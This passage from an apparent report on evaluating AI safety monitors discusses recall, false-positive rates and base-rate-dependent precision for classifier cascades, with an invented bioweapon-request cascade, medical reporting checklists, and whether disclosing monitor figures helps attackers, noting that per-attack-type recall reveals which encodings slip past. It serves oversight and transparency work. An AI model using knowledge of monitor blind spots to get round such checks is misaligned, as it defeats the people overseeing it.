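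5. Recall and FPR with intervals. A test with few errors can make a detector look perfect. The service that Tuzhykov tested flagged none of about 115 harmless English messages in the payment fraud set, so its measured precision was 100%. With the lower limit for recall and the upper limit for FPR, precision at a base rate of 1% would be only 19.5%.
6. Precision over a range of plausible base rates. The operator rarely knows the true base rate, and a reader may have a different one. Tuzhykov gives precision at 1%, 5% and 10%, but harmful messages could be much rarer than that on many platforms. At one in 10,000, the 19.5% would fall to about 0.2%.
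7. False alarms per day at a stated volume. This number determines how many reviewers the operator needs, or how many innocent users it blocks.

### A sample report

Here is a complete report for an invented cascade that looks for requests for help with biological weapons.

| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 400 | 99,999 |
| Escalated by the first stage | 392 (98.0%) | 3,999 (4.0%) |
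| Flagged by the final classifier | 372 (94.9% of those escalated) | 20 (0.50% of those escalated) |
| Whole cascade, with 95% interval | Recall 93.0% (90.1% to 95.1%) | FPR 0.020% (0.013% to 0.031%) |

> Each item is one exchange: a user's message and the model's reply. The positives are attacks that got a harmful answer from the model when it ran without the monitor, one from each of 400 participants in a bounty program. The negatives come from a random sample of 100,000 live exchanges in March. The cascade flagged 21 of these, and two reviewers read all 21, judged one harmful and counted the other 20 as false alarms. They did not read the unflagged exchanges, which count as negatives. The operator set both thresholds in February, on other attacks and other traffic, and has not changed them since. The first stage uses 0.5% as much compute per exchange as the final classifier and escalates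 4.0% of live traffic, so the cascade uses 4.5% as much compute as running the final classifier on everything. At 2 million exchanges a day, the cascade raises about 400 false alarms a day (260 to 620). The base rate is uncertain, so the table below gives precision for a range of base rates.

| Base rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
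| 1% | 18,600 | 396 | 98% (97% to 99%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,860 | 400 | 82% (75% to 88%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 186 | 400 | 32% (23% to 42%) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 19 | 400 | 4.4% (2.9% to 6.7%) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 400 | 0.46% (0.30% to 0.72%) |

The intervals for recall and FPR are Wilson intervals, and those for precision use the log-odds method. Reading 21 exchanges was enough to estimate the FPR, because although a few of the unread exchanges may be harmful, they are too few to change an FPR based on 100,000 items.

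The live sample also helps a reader choose a row. One real attack among 100,000 exchanges suggests a base rate of about 1 in 100,000, with an interval from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 17,000. This interval rules out the first three rows if the cascade catches live attacks about as often as it caught test attacks. Attackers could adapt to the monitor and make that assumption false, in which case the recall of 93% would also be wrong.

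### Guidance from medicine

Medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is the current version, and several of its 30 items match the list above. Researchers should say where and how they found their patients, and whether they selected them consecutively, at random or for convenience. They should explain each cut-off, the medical term for a threshold, and say whether they chose it in advance. They should also give a table of test results against true diagnoses, intervals for the estimates, and a diagram of how many patients passed through each step of the study. For a cascade, this diagram would contain the raw counts for each stage.

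STARD also covers some points that the shorter list leaves out:

- Whether the people who made the true diagnosis knew the test result. A reviewer who knows that a monitor flagged an exchange may be more inclined to call it harmful.
- How the researchers handled unclear and missing results. SkillSieve's four split jury votes showed how much this can matter, since counting them as malicious produced three of its five false alarms.
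- How many cases the researchers planned to include, and why.
- Who paid for the study. ImproveIT Solutions, a software company, commissioned and funded Tuzhykov's test, which Tuzhykov discloses.

Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a test's recall and specificity vary with the patients and with the tests those patients have already had. A final classifier's recall and specificity likewise depend on the first stage, because the classifier receives only the cases that stage escalates. But STARD does not require reporting precision at several base rates or the cost of the test, so a report on a cascade could satisfy all 30 items and still omit its expected precision in use.

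The checklist has had a modest effect. Evaluations after 2003 found that studies reported on average 1.4 more items than before. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. A version for AI, STARD-AI, followed in 2025. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that its extra length could discourage researchers from using it, which is a reason to keep a minimum list for cascades short.

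### Datasets built from a detector's flags

Huang and colleagues propose a protocol for a related problem, in which a team runs a detector over a large pool of items and treats whatever it flags as a dataset. The protocol has seven rules:

1. Use an official record of the events instead of a detector wherever one exists.
2. Measure precision on the pool where the detector will run, or calculate it from that pool's base rate.
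3. Report the base rate, recall, FPR, the share of flagged items that are false, and the average size of the false items relative to the real ones.
4. State the time scale of any statistic that divides a change by its usual variation.
5. Calculate how often the detector would flag pure noise.
6. Don't divide each item's result by a quantity that is often close to zero.
7. Before comparing methods, check that even a perfect method would beat the baseline by more than random variation.

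The second and third rules apply to cascades. Following the fifth would have exposed the error that gave the paper's own detector an FPR of 36%. The detector's threshold was nominally ten standard deviations, but the program compared price moves over two minutes with the standard deviation of moves over one second. Random moves grow with the square root of time, so the effective threshold was 10/√120, or about 0.9 standard deviations, which random noise exceeds 36% of the time. In a simulation with a base rate of 2%, this detector had a precision of 5.3%, while a correctly scaled one with a threshold of three standard deviations reached 88.2%.

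A dataset built this way includes the detector's false positives. The scan of stock-index futures produced 844 supposed announcements, but 498 of them (59%) never happened. Nearly all of these false events were in the window for inflation figures. After quality checks, 473 false events and 308 real ones remained.

Such errors can make an effect look smaller or larger, depending on how it is measured. Huang and colleagues measured how far prices had moved five seconds after each event. The average was 0.79 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for the official announcements and 0.48 for the detected ones, so the false events made the effect look smaller. But when they divided this by the average move over two hours, the result was larger for the detected list (0.082) than for the official one (0.068). The false events had smaller moves, and they reduced the two-hour average proportionally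 more than the five-second average. A researcher who had only the detected list could not have known the direction of the error.

These magnitudes come from one financial dataset and a faulty detector, but the mechanism is general. If the invented cascade runs at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, about 96% of the exchanges it flags are harmless. A team that treated every flagged exchange as an attack would mostly be studying harmless exchanges with biology students. If the team trained the next classifier on the flagged exchanges, it would learn to repeat the cascade's false alarms, and its training data would include none of the attacks the cascade missed.

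### Would publishing these figures help attackers?

Readers need to know how an operator chose a threshold, but they don't need its value, which is of little use to an attacker who can't see the scores. Operators may still object that publishing base rates or thresholds would help attackers, but Anthropic has already published its cascade's live escalation rate and flag rate, and even the weights it uses to add the two stages' scores.

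Base rates are a little more sensitive. A group of attackers could use an exact count of detected attacks to work out whether the operator had noticed their attempts. If the group made ten attempts in a month and the operator reported three, the group would know that at least seven went undetected. The operator can avoid this by reporting a range. The European Commission already requires platforms that face spammers and fraudsters to publish something similar, a measure of users' exposure to illegal or forbidden content, such as that content's share of all views.

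The objection is much stronger for recall reported separately for each kind of attack. If a monitor catches 99% of plain requests but only 60% of those written in a certain code, attackers who see both figures will know what to try. They can learn some of this by testing the service themselves, as Tuzhykov did with 2,332 messages, but an operator can ban accounts that send hundreds of attacks.

Most of the seven items can therefore be public, at least as a range, and an outside evaluator can check the rest:

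| Item | In public | To an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | Totals for each stage | Counts for each kind of attack |
| Collection of test data | Sources, dates, unit and labeling method | The items themselves, including missed attacks |
| Thresholds | How the operator set them and on which data | Their values |
| Escalation rate and cost | A range, such as 3% to 5% of traffic | Exact figures |
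| Recall and FPR | Overall figures with intervals | Recall for each kind of attack |
| Base rate and precision | Precision across the plausible range | Monthly estimates and the audits behind them |
| False alarms | Number per million exchanges, if daily volume is confidential | Number per day |

Two laws offer precedents for withholding details openly. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms may remove information from their published risk and audit reports if publishing it would create significant security vulnerabilities. The European Commission says they should do so only exceptionally, mark each removal visibly and justify it to regulators. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, similarly requires developers to describe and justify any redactions in their safety disclosures and keep the full text for five years, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

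Self-reported figures also need outside checks. Zornetta (2026) says critics have long seen platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and examines how independent auditors could make them more reliable. For AI, the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces European rules, in force since August 10, 2026, on how the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models and protects confidential information. Similar rules would let evaluators see a monitor's missed attacks and exact thresholds while keeping them confidential. The evaluator should draw the sample of live traffic itself, because an operator that chooses the sample can lower its FPR by picking easy negatives.
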